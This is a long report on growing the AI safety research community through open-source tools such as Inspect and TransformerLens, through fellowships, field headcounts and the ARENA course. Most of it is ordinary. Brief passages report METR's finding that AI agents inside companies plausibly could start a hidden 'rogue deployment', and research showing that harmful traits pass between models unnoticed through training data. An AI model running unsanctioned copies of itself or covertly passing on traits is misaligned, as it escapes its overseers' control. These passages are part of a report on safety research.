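# Building a global AI safety research community through open-source software and training programmes

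## The AI safety research community and what it lacks

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Technical researchers test what AI models can do, study how they work inside and look for ways to make their behaviour more reliable. Policy researchers work on the laws, standards and institutions that govern the companies building AI systems. The field is small, and some of its members work to expand it. This work, usually called field-building, aims to produce more or better researchers, groups and tools rather than research findings.

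People disagree about how far the field extends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on biased algorithms or privacy breaches counts, as does work on AI-assisted terrorism. They also show that many people in the field talk and act as though only catastrophic risks from future systems counted. Published headcounts mostly follow this narrower usage.

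### What the researchers do and where they work

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might check whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Many researchers doubt that such tests will be enough, because a system could behave well under test for the wrong reasons. This is one reason researchers study mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal computations that produce a model's outputs. Other researchers work on how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. In one proposed method, debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from a second system, often a copy of the first, and a person judges which side won. Researchers hope that people can judge the argument even when they could not check the answer themselves.

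Some of this work happens inside the companies that build the models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a programme for outside researchers, some of whom found that one model can pass a trait to another unnoticed. They had a model with a preference for owls produce sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, though only when both models had the same base model. A developer who trains one model on another's output therefore cannot rely on reading the data to detect harmful traits.

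Non-profits do a good deal of the independent testing. METR, based in Berkeley, California, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Safety research at universities is harder to identify, since many academics do it without using the label.

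### Why people enlarge the field on purpose

The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide attributes only some of that growth to organic causes and treats field-building as a career in its own right.

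The usual argument for continuing is the pace of AI progress. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI is still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks. He drew a conclusion from this about policymakers, not about training. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, spoke directly about the shortage of people. She told Business Insider, in an interview relayed in Chinese by 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of people. It had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

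The rapid growth of AI safety research is an argument against further efforts to build the community. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent at the two held so far in 2026, according to a count that used a language model to sort titles and abstracts. The count's compilers could check the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and only 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the specialised organisations. The compilers concluded that field-builders should care more about the quality and relevance of research than about increasing the number of researchers. That seems right as a warning against chasing numbers, but METR was struggling to hire in the same year, so a growing literature does not by itself supply the people an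 evaluator needs.

### Open-source projects, training and work for non-programmers

Open-source software, one of field-builders' three main tools, is code published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A newcomer contributes by making a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, who keeps the project working, reviews it. Nobody has to admit or hire the newcomer first, and the result is a public record of work with other people. Such a record may matter to employers. MATS, a non-profit that runs a well-known research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They put more trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong reference from a colleague they knew, than in credentials, interviews or publications.

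Training comes in several lengths. Introductory courses, usually part-time, cover the main ideas and arguments. Intensive courses last from a few days to a few months and build practical skills through exercises. Research fellowships fund newcomers to do research under a mentor, usually for several months. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks with a stipend of $5,000 a month, a further $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Companies also run fellowships, such as the one OpenAI announced for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes open to people without industry contacts and notes that most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications, though application windows are short and many open only once or twice a year.

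The AI safety research community also needs generalists, who run operations, programmes or organisations and do not do research. They do work that requires no programming, such as recruiting fellows, booking rooms, paying mentors and keeping a local group going after its founder leaves.

Lucía, an invented example of a newcomer to the field, tests software for a bank in Medellín. She takes an introductory course online in the evenings, and a classmate points her to an open-source library of evaluations. Her first pull request corrects an error in the instructions, and her third adds a test in Spanish, which the maintainer sends back twice before accepting. She uses her holidays for a two-week intensive course and then applies for a fellowship. The application takes longer than she expected. A real applicant, yeedrag (2025), reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences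 Results* spending 22 hours on a single application to MATS, 13 of them on separate questions for individual mentors' projects, and getting no offer. Lucía is also turned down, but another fellowship accepts her six months later, and she finishes it with a short paper and a reference. Her classmate, who never wanted to do research, now organises the course for the next group in Medellín.

### How many people work in the field

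McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he raised his estimate to about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The 2022 estimate has some support from Hilton (2023), who also estimated 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, but with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

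For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that carries out long web searches. He then visited their websites and used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. He described the number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The guesses total 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones.

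Readers found errors in both directions, though most thought the total was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. That leaves out academics who do the same work without using the label, and the list also lacked many Chinese groups. The table listed 10 people at the centre, but the researcher would have put the number at about 18. Another reader noticed that McAleese's second count had also raised his figures for past years, and inferred that the present figure might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. McAleese accepted much of this. He had suggested earlier, in a forum thread titled *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations.

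Some of the rise from 400 to 1,100 comes from counting differently. McAleese estimated that the Leverhulme Centre, a research institute in Cambridge, had 5 people in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of those 25 worked on the relevant risks, which would make the number about 6.

No count of the whole field for 2026 seems to exist, but the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a partial one, covering four companies, in March 2026. Her column also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The companies had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai used a broad definition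 that included people on temporary fellowships and people who protect users' mental health. Even so, Anthropic replied that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number. McAleese had put Anthropic's number at 40. The two counts were made within about six months of each other, so the threefold difference suggests how much the figures depend on the definition of safety work.

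The figure of 1,100 is best taken as a rough headcount of self-described safety organisations in autumn 2025, and is probably well below the number of people whose work would qualify as AI safety. 80,000 Hours has elsewhere written of "a few thousand people" working on the most important risks, quoted in Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?*.

### Which people are scarce

A May 2026 review of the field's hiring needs drew on about three years of published posts and documents, plus a few interviews. It found that the field has many juniors and few people to lead them.

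| Kind of work | Who is coming in | Who is hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates expected in 2026 | Senior researchers, research managers, information-security specialists |
| Policy and governance | Graduates of some 15 to 20 fellowships, probably several hundred a year | People who combine technical and policy knowledge; experienced political operators |
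| Operations and field-building | Many applicants, few training programmes | Generalists who know the field, above all senior ones |
| Grantmaking | Few newcomers, often junior; 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world | People able to judge proposals |
| Leading and founding organisations | Graduates of a few incubators, and researchers who move into management | Probably leaders, though the evidence is anecdotal |

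The evidence behind the table is uneven. The author had been in the field for four months, relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, including MATS, and found almost nothing public about hiring in policy organisations. The technical row has the strongest support because employers interviewed by MATS described the same pattern. A senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors, so organisations hire people who need little supervision. MATS calls those interviews a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and as a training provider it has a stake in the subject.

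### Why the number of graduates says little

A single year's fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates, about twice as many people as McAleese found in the entire field. If the field were short only of people, the shortage should be nearly over.

Part of the explanation is double counting. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists one fellow who already had a doctorate in the subject and had completed two other technical safety fellowships, so three programmes can each count the same person as a graduate. Some graduates return to their studies or take other jobs. The larger problem is that most fellows are junior, while the unfilled posts require experience. A programme that sends a hundred juniors into a field short of supervisors makes that shortage worse for now. Demand may also change while people are still in training. Employers told MATS that they expect to need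 fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it.

Even when a graduate goes straight into a scarce post, the programme may not be the reason. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a fellow already had a job offer in the field, the programme may teach them a great deal without increasing the number of people who work in it.

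A selection effect is an apparent result of a programme that comes from whom it admitted or who answered its survey. Many research fellowships admit fewer than 3 in 100 applicants, according to the May 2026 review, and yeedrag had heard that one MATS cohort admitted 8 in 100. People chosen this selectively would often do well without the fellowship, so their later success does not by itself show that the fellowship helped. Surveys of former fellows can further exaggerate a programme's effect if those who found work in the field are more likely to reply than those who left it.

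## Running an open-source project that newcomers can use and join

Research fellowships turn away most applicants. An open-source project has no fixed number of places, but it has to offer something people want to use, and its maintainers need time to read what newcomers send them. Finding that time has proved harder than finding users. Inspect Evals, a library of AI evaluations that recruited volunteers in organised groups, stopped accepting code for new evaluations in May 2026.

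### What to release

A language model turns text into numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability need to read and change those numbers while the model runs. Anthropic had a private tool for this, Garcon, but outsiders had very little. Neel Nanda ran into this problem when he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, so he wrote TransformerLens.

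TransformerLens lets a researcher save, edit, remove or replace any activation and see how the model's output changes. Suppose she wants to know which part of a model carries information about a person's name. She runs the model on two sentences that differ only in the name, then copies one component's activations from one run into the other. If the model's answer switches to the other name, that component probably carries the information. Nanda wanted people outside the companies to be able to do such work, and pointed out that many open problems need only a small model and a notebook in Google Colab, a service for running code through a web browser.

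Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024, does a similar job for evaluations. An evaluator has to set a model a series of tasks, let it use tools such as a web browser, isolate any code it runs from the rest of the computer, score the results and record every step. Inspect has ready-made parts for all of this. Its companion, Inspect Evals, is a collection of evaluations that people can run on any model. The collection was meant to end a situation that Inspect's lead developer, JJ Allaire, described in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, in which separate organisations each wrote their own version of the same benchmark (a standard evaluation for comparing models) and nobody outside could check it. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, also argued that a government's safety tests are easier to trust when independent researchers can inspect the methods.

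Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes in detail why the organisation gave up its private framework. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, had run tens of thousands of samples on that framework. Its staff worried that they would lose control over design decisions, wait longer for new features and spend weeks moving their existing evaluations. They switched after a three-month trial, partly because they expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken them months to build. They were also impressed that Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and slower replies might have put them off even if the software was good.

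TransformerLens and Inspect both began as tools that their developers needed for their own work. Someone who starts a project purely to build the field may have no such need, and would probably do better to improve a tool that people already use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a research engineer at Anthropic, gave this advice to people attending a hackathon, an event where participants build software in a day or a weekend. He wrote that "almost all projects started at hackathons die young." He offered no data, but the claim is plausible because a weekend project usually has no users to report problems. He also warned that people without experience would spend most of their time learning how to contribute, but he thought this was still worthwhile.

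EleutherAI's volunteers took on a much larger project. They met in 2020 on Discord, a chat platform, and set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, which OpenAI let outsiders use only through its own service. They assembled training data, wrote software for training and testing models, and published all of it along with the models. The group became a non-profit research institute in 2023. EleutherAI's *Interpretability* lists two products of particular use to safety researchers: a suite of models for controlled experiments on training, and a library for the Tuned Lens, a method for reading off what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Few volunteer groups could repeat this, because EleutherAI depended on donated computing power to train its models.

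### How many people use the tools and contribute to them

When Allaire announced Inspect Evals in late 2024, more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect. By mid-2026 AISI counted more than 240. TransformerLens had 90 contributors in September 2024, according to *transformer-lens*, Snyk's page rating the software package's health. In 2025 a commenter on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, said that over 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo.

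Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* records 115.5 million downloads of Inspect, including 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. The total includes downloads by automated systems that reinstall the package each time they test a program, so one busy team can account for thousands. By comparison, Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai*, an entry in a directory of projects for beginners, lists 2,170 stars (bookmarks) and 550 forks (personal copies of the code) for June 2026.

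Inspect Evals had only 307 stars but 208 forks in December 2025, according to Good First Issue. Contributors normally fork a project before proposing a change, so the high ratio of forks to stars suggests that many of the people who found it came to work on it. Its influence is also wider than its star count suggests. An AISI researcher reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation based its version of Cybench, a cybersecurity evaluation, on the copy in Inspect Evals.

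A count of contributors doesn't distinguish someone who corrected one spelling mistake from someone who contributed as much as Anthony Duong. According to BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, Duong spent a few weekends fixing known problems in TransformerLens. He later worked full time on Inspect for seven months. *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* reports that maintainers accepted 56 of his pull requests across four repositories, and that another organisation, Meridian Labs, based two of its packages on his code. BlueDot recommends that other experienced programmers start the same way, by picking two to five problems that a project has marked as suitable for beginners and setting aside 20 to 40 hours. Duong's progress shows how far open-source work can take someone who is already a capable engineer, but not how well it teaches a beginner. Most of the research on whether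 contributors stay comes from other fields.

### Organising volunteers into cohorts

A volunteer working alone may choose a task that is too hard, misread the paper it is based on, write several hundred lines of code, and leave when a reviewer points out the mistake. The maintainers of Inspect Evals tried to prevent this by organising volunteers into groups. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how one technical project manager supervised 5 to 10 engineers for five weeks. Most of the work was porting, which means rewriting a published evaluation so that it runs in Inspect. The maintainers listed evaluations to port, scored each for difficulty, and prioritised those that tested abilities the collection covered poorly.

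1. **Onboarding.** The volunteers spend the first week getting started. They receive a specification that sets out what they must deliver each week.
2. **Planning.** Each engineer writes a plan that covers the scope of the evaluation, how it works, how it will score answers and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer review the plan before the engineer writes the code.
3. **Drafting.** The engineer opens a draft pull request, and the manager and a peer comment on it. The group tracks progress through short regular meetings and a shared task board.
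4. **Peer checking.** Volunteers work in pairs and run each other's evaluations on part of the data. Reviewers also read the logs to make sure that a strong model or a person can complete the tasks, because a broken tool can make a capable model look incapable.
5. **Reporting.** The engineer submits the final pull request with a report of the results.

The planning step probably saves the most time, because a reviewer can correct a misunderstanding in a two-page plan far more quickly than in finished code. The method is still a lot of work for a manager with ten engineers, who has to review ten plans and ten pull requests in about four weeks and answer questions as well. Peer review reduces that work and gives volunteers practice reading other people's code.

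Abbas and colleagues, who ran the programme, conclude that cohorts increase contributions while maintaining quality. They do not report how many volunteers started, finished or contributed again, and they do not compare cohort members with volunteers who worked alone. One volunteer who stayed, Matt Fisher, had about 20 years of experience in software. He joined as a contributor in July 2024 and became the project's main senior engineer, on contract, in January 2025.

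### Checking a ported evaluation

A port of an evaluation is useful only if it gives the same results as the original. Maintainers therefore run the same model on the new version and expect its score to be within 5 per cent of the published one. Running the full evaluation can be expensive, so volunteers often test a random sample instead, capped at $100 or 10 to 20 per cent of the data.

Suppose a model answered 60 per cent of the 2,000 questions in a published evaluation correctly. A volunteer in a cohort ports the evaluation perfectly and tests the same model on 200 of the questions. The model will still rarely score exactly 60 per cent, because some samples contain more hard questions than others. The standard error, which measures the usual size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of p on n questions. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95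 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or ±6.8 points.

The volunteer's score could therefore easily be between 53 and 67 per cent, while the maintainers want it between 55 and 65. A correct port would fall outside their range about 15 per cent of the time. (The chance falls to about 13 per cent if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, because the sample is a tenth of a finite set.) Abbas and colleagues don't make clear whether they mean 5 points or 5 per cent of the published score. If they mean 5 per cent, the range is 57 to 63, and nearly four in ten correct ports would fall outside it.

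The rule can also miss mistakes. If a bug lowers the model's true accuracy from 60 to 55 per cent, a test on 200 questions will still pass about half the time. The volunteer would need about 370 questions to narrow the 95 per cent interval to ±5 points.

When a score falls outside the range, the maintainers investigate instead of rejecting it automatically. This happens fairly often, since many researchers publish a score without the settings that produced it, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. But a volunteer can spend days looking for a mistake that does not exist. Testing the model on another 200 questions before searching the code would often show whether the difference is due to chance.

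Asking the same questions again helps much less than adding new ones. The variance of a model's score on n questions is (V + E/K)/n, where K is the number of times the model answers each question, V is the variance in average score between questions, and E is the variance in score between answers to the same question. Abbas and colleagues estimate V and E by running 100 random questions ten times each, and stop adding repeats when E/K is much smaller than V. If the example's total variance of 0.24 splits into a V of 0.18 and an E of 0.06, asking every question four times reduces the margin from 6.8 points to 6.1, and further repeats could never bring it below 5.9. For the same money, the volunteer could have asked four times as many questions and halved the margin.

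### Comparing two models

People often use these evaluations to find out which of two models is better. Suppose model A answers 120 of the 200 questions correctly and model B answers 132, a lead of 6 percentage points. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each question. Another way to judge the lead is to combine the standard errors of the two scores as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), but this treats the scores as independent even though both models answered the same questions.

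Suppose both models get the same 112 questions right and the same 60 wrong. These 172 questions contribute nothing to the gap. Of the remaining 28, only B is right on 20 and only A is right on 8. The difference between the models' scores on each question is 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n.

| Method | Standard error of the 6-point lead | 95 per cent interval |
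|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 4.8 points | −3.4 to 15.4 |
| Paired comparison | 2.6 points | 0.9 to 11.1 |

If the analyst treats the scores as independent, the interval includes zero and B's lead could easily be chance. The paired interval excludes zero, so the same answers give fairly good evidence that B is better. The paired method takes no extra work if somebody has kept the score for each question and not only the average.

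Ranking many models by comparing them in pairs can show differences that do not exist. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would seem to differ at the usual 5 per cent error rate. Readers cannot see this problem on leaderboards that list average scores without a margin of error. A newcomer who learns to calculate the margin can find mistakes in published comparisons, so statistical checking is a good early task for people who are stronger in mathematics than in software.

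### When reviewers run out of time

The maintainers of Inspect Evals promised contributors a first response to a pull request within three days and later responses within 24 hours. In a 2025 funding request on Manifund, they estimated that they needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to meet these targets more than 80 per cent of the time, but expected to have fewer than 45. They did not say what period these figures covered, though the staff hours they listed suggest a week. The project's growth had made the shortage worse, because more users and contributors brought more code to review.

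Contributors who supplied statements for the request were happy with the service. One usually received reviews within a day, and Duong received five out of six within three working days, but people who had waited for weeks and given up were less likely to write in. Users were more critical. Staff at AISI and its US counterpart reported that some evaluations crashed and others failed silently, so they had to do their own checks. A change in another organisation's software could also stop an evaluation from working, or alter its results without anyone noticing. Each accepted evaluation therefore needs maintenance long after the volunteer who contributed it has left.

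By 2026 the collection had grown to more than 120 evaluations, and the maintainers decided they could not look after many more. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains the change they made on 8 May. Contributors now keep new evaluations in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to them, and Inspect Evals lists the evaluations in a register. The maintainers had found that thorough checks on every submission created too much friction, while lighter checks left users unsure what they could rely on. Most quality checks now inform users rather than block a listing.

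The register's automated checks confirm, for example, that an evaluation's code exists and that the evaluation isn't already listed. For new entries and major changes, Inspect Evals also uses Claude to check whether the evaluation matches its description and whether the code is safe to run. Maintainers can overrule Claude, and contributors can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

These changes probably make it easier to share an evaluation but harder to learn from doing so. Volunteers in a cohort had an experienced engineer read their plan and code, whereas a newcomer who lists an evaluation in the register may have only automated comments to learn from. The maintainers at first continued to welcome corrections to existing evaluations, but under Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), they accept pull requests only from contributors they have approved in advance. Lucía, the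 invented software tester from Medellín, could no longer begin by correcting the instructions. She could report the problem and upload logs that demonstrate it, which would still be useful practice, but she would not have an accepted pull request to show an employer.

TransformerLens had a different bottleneck. Until recently, its maintainers had to rewrite each new type of model by hand to fit the library, and requests came in faster than they could meet them. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new version that leaves the original model as it is and connects to it through a small adapter. The library now supports 48 architectures, the basic designs on which models are built, up from about two dozen families of models. Writing an adapter takes much less work than rewriting a model, and Jonah Larson, now the main maintainer, hopes to document the process well enough that contributors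 won't need to understand the whole library. Projects that want newcomers can often gain more from this kind of redesign than from appealing for more volunteers.

### Paying for upkeep

Many organisations benefit from a shared tool, but no single one has to pay for it. AISI had funded Inspect Evals from the start, and in 2025 the maintainers asked it to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, twice as many as they had. They expected to get £53,000 for September to November, enough for 1.2 full-time staff. Part of the cut came from value-added tax, which they now had to pay out of the total. They asked donors on Manifund for a further $50,000 as bridge funding and warned that without it, most reviews and bug fixes might nearly stop, depending on what they cut.

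The money came from individuals. Nanda gave the last $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $10,000. Both gave from budgets that Manifund had allotted to them, and both thought a larger funder should support the project in the long term. Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Generality Labs, a non-profit in London, now maintains Inspect Evals.

TransformerLens was in a similar position. Bryce Meyer, its maintainer at the time, asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months' work on the new version and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda paid for the two months and disclosed a conflict of interest, since he had created the library and some of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later found enough funding to work full time until the end of 2025, then needed to step back. Larson, a former colleague he had introduced to the project, took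 over in February 2026. The handover went well, but it depended on Meyer knowing a suitable person who was free.

Duong had hoped for about $15,000 a month, to replace what he could earn in industry. He received $10,000 a month for two months, then worked unpaid for five. Only people with savings or another income can do that, so a project that relies on unpaid labour will tend to draw its most active contributors from richer households and countries.

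Some donors pay for shared infrastructure. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists $63,000 for the EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 members hosted by EleutherAI and two other organisations. The coalition has created a common format for evaluation results so researchers can compare scores from different sources. Projects like this are easier to describe to donors than routine maintenance such as answering bug reports, which may be one reason maintenance has so often depended on short-term money.

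### Contributions written by coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that can write, run and correct a program with little human help. They can produce a pull request very quickly, but a maintainer still has to read it to understand it. codenote's blog post *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* attributes four decisions from January 2026 to AI-generated submissions. The creator of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its rewards for reporting security flaws. Ghostty's founder announced that he would close unsolicited AI-written pull requests without discussion, and tldraw's founder began to reject all pull requests from outsiders automatically. Jazzband, a group that maintained 84 Python projects, announced that it would shut down.

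The maintainers of Inspect Evals took a friendlier line. In Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* they encourage contributors to use coding agents, on these conditions:

- A person must review and test all AI-written code before submitting it.
- An agent may open a pull request only as a draft, and its user must check the draft before asking for a review.
- Contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers. They may use AI to write the initial description of a pull request or to answer comments that the project has labelled as AI-generated.
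- The maintainers label their own AI-generated comments.

They also ask contributors to have the agent keep a list of anything it is unsure about, so that the person knows where to look first. The maintainers use a language model for the first review of a pull request. They later decided to accept code only from approved contributors, but they did not give poor AI-written work as the reason, and their trouble with reviewing began before these rules.

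Other projects have different rules on AI use. The developers of Godot (2026), a tool for making video games, require people to write all substantial code themselves. They also forbid AI-generated text in discussions, but allow machine translation of human-written text. Inspect Evals has no such exception in its rules. A project that hopes to attract contributors from many countries should copy Godot's exception for translation, because a good programmer with weak English may otherwise have to choose between breaking the rules and staying silent. The maintainers of Wagtail, software for building websites, also worry about restrictions that would keep such people out.

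For field-builders, the effect of AI-generated contributions on learning matters as much as their effect on workload. Maintainers often reserve small, easy problems for beginners, which are the ones an AI agent can solve most quickly. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, set such problems aside so that people could learn from them, so its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bans AI-generated solutions to them. The developers of webpack, a tool for web programmers, object to contributors pasting a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and sending back the result. Even when the code is good, this can defeat the purpose of review, because the maintainer spends time teaching a contributor who doesn't learn.

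Agents can also help newcomers get started. One former iPhone developer, who was changing careers and normally worked in a different programming language, used an agent for the first time to add a moral reasoning evaluation to Inspect Evals. The maintainers accepted it within three weeks. He found the work similar to his previous work and thought it might suit him, which is one of the things open-source work is supposed to help people discover. However, he was already an experienced engineer who knew how to test software, so a beginner with the same agent might not notice when it was wrong.

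Nobody seems to have measured how agents have affected newcomers to AI safety projects, so the evidence is mainly maintainers' rules and complaints. It suggests an accepted pull request is now weaker evidence of a person's ability than it used to be. Employers interviewed by MATS valued having worked with a candidate, and a maintainer can still speak from experience about someone who answered questions well and corrected their own mistakes. Newcomers therefore have good reason to stay with one project long enough for its maintainers to get to know them.

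### Whether public tools help developers build more capable AI

Some people in AI safety think most evaluations do more for capabilities than for safety. A benchmark in mathematics or programming gives AI companies a target, and software that makes the benchmark easier to run lets them test improvements faster. If they are right, a field-building project that trains volunteers by having them work on evaluations could speed up the technology those volunteers are worried about.

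Abbas and colleagues accept that evaluation tools are "inherently dual-use", meaning that people can use them for good or harm, but say that they concentrate on evaluations relevant to safety and work closely with safety organisations. This is only partly convincing, because Inspect Evals also covers programming, mathematics and general knowledge, and Allaire announced at its launch that it included most of the benchmarks that AI companies usually report. A better defence is that those benchmarks were already public and the companies could run them without help, so a free, tested version probably helps people outside the companies most. The same argument applies to TransformerLens, since Anthropic had its own tool before outsiders did.

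The argument does not cover new evaluations, or difficult ones that few people can run. One maintainer of Inspect Evals has said that the critics have a point. He suggests that anyone about to publish an evaluation ask whether they would mind AI companies training their models to do well on it. They might welcome this for a test of moral reasoning. For very hard mathematics, they would have to decide whether knowing how good the models are is worth possibly helping to improve them.

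Publishing can also spoil an evaluation, because if the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score higher from having seen the answers. Developers can partly avoid this by releasing the software and keeping the questions private, but Abbas and colleagues note that there is no standard way to give trusted researchers access to private questions. The register makes the maintainer's question more important, because contributors now publish evaluations in their own repositories before they ask for a listing. The register's automated checks look for dangerous code, such as programs that steal passwords, but they don't cover whether an AI company could use the evaluation to make its models more capable.

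## Designing an intensive course for practitioners

Teaching is the main job on an intensive course, whereas the maintainers of an open-source project teach newcomers in whatever time they have left after keeping the software working. The best-documented example in AI safety is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which teaches machine-learning engineering in London to people who want to do technical safety research. ARENA 8.0 ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, and 26 of the 27 people who started it finished. ARENA tests applicants' programming before admitting them, so its results apply to competent programmers, not beginners.

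### Five weeks of exercises

Each week covers one subject. At the end of ARENA 8.0, participants named their favourite part and estimated how long it would have taken them to learn each subject to the same standard on their own.

| Week | What participants do | Weeks to learn it alone | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals (optional) | Build and train small neural networks in PyTorch, a widely used programming library | 2.6 | 5 |
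| Interpretability | Build a language model, then work out which of its parts produce a particular behaviour | 2.4 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Train programs by rewarding successful actions, then apply the same methods to language models | 3.3 | 8 |
| Evaluations | Write a multiple-choice test, build an AI agent and measure what it can do | 1.3 | 1 |
| Project | Reproduce or extend a published result, and plan the next career step | not asked | 3 |

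The subjects build on one another, so ARENA lets people skip only the first week. For example, participants need to understand language models before they can train one with reinforcement learning. They also learn to use two of the field's main shared tools, TransformerLens in the second week and Inspect in the fourth.

### A day spent building GPT-2

On one day, participants build GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They write the model one part at a time. The first part turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. A later part, called attention, brings in information from other words in the text, and small mistakes in it can be hard to see.

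Suppose the model has reached the third word of a sentence, and attention gives the three words so far scores of 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives the words weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, the rest of the sentence is also in the computer's memory, and the code has to hide it because the model is meant to learn to predict the fourth word. If a pair of participants forget to hide that word and its score is 3, it receives a weight of 0.64, and the model can copy the word instead of learning to predict it.

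Despite the mistake, the program runs without an error message and the training results look excellent. The pair can discover the mistake by asking the model to write something new, because it produces nonsense when there is no next word to copy. They can also load the numbers that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned in training into their code and check whether the two models give the same output. An exercise with a known right answer lets people correct themselves many times in a day. One ARENA 8.0 participant left the GPT-2 day feeling they had learned months of work in a few hours.

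### Partners, teaching assistants and a shared building

Most days begin with a lecture, and participants then work through exercises in pairs. In pair programming, one person writes the code while the other reads it and asks questions, and they take turns. At the end of the day, everyone scans a QR code with their phone and fills in a two-minute form about how well they worked with their partner. A program uses the answers to arrange later pairs.

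Participants disagreed about pair programming more than about anything else in the course. Many called it the most valuable way to study the material, while others liked it much less. TARA, a part-time course in the Asia-Pacific region that uses ARENA's exercises, changed the pairs every week without using a form like ARENA's pairing form, and some of its participants felt that differences in skill held them back. ARENA's form is an easy way to reduce this problem. However, it could pair up the people nobody wants to work with, so a teacher should check the pairs before announcing them.

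Pairs who get stuck can call a teaching assistant through Slack, a workplace chat service. ARENA 8.0 had a head teaching assistant and three others who took turns, and participants praised them more than any other part of the course. About ten of the 26 participants criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, although a similar number thought they were very good. Some suggested reading the material first and using the lecture time for questions. ARENA is considering afternoon drop-in sessions on the hardest days, which would help people who do not like to ask.

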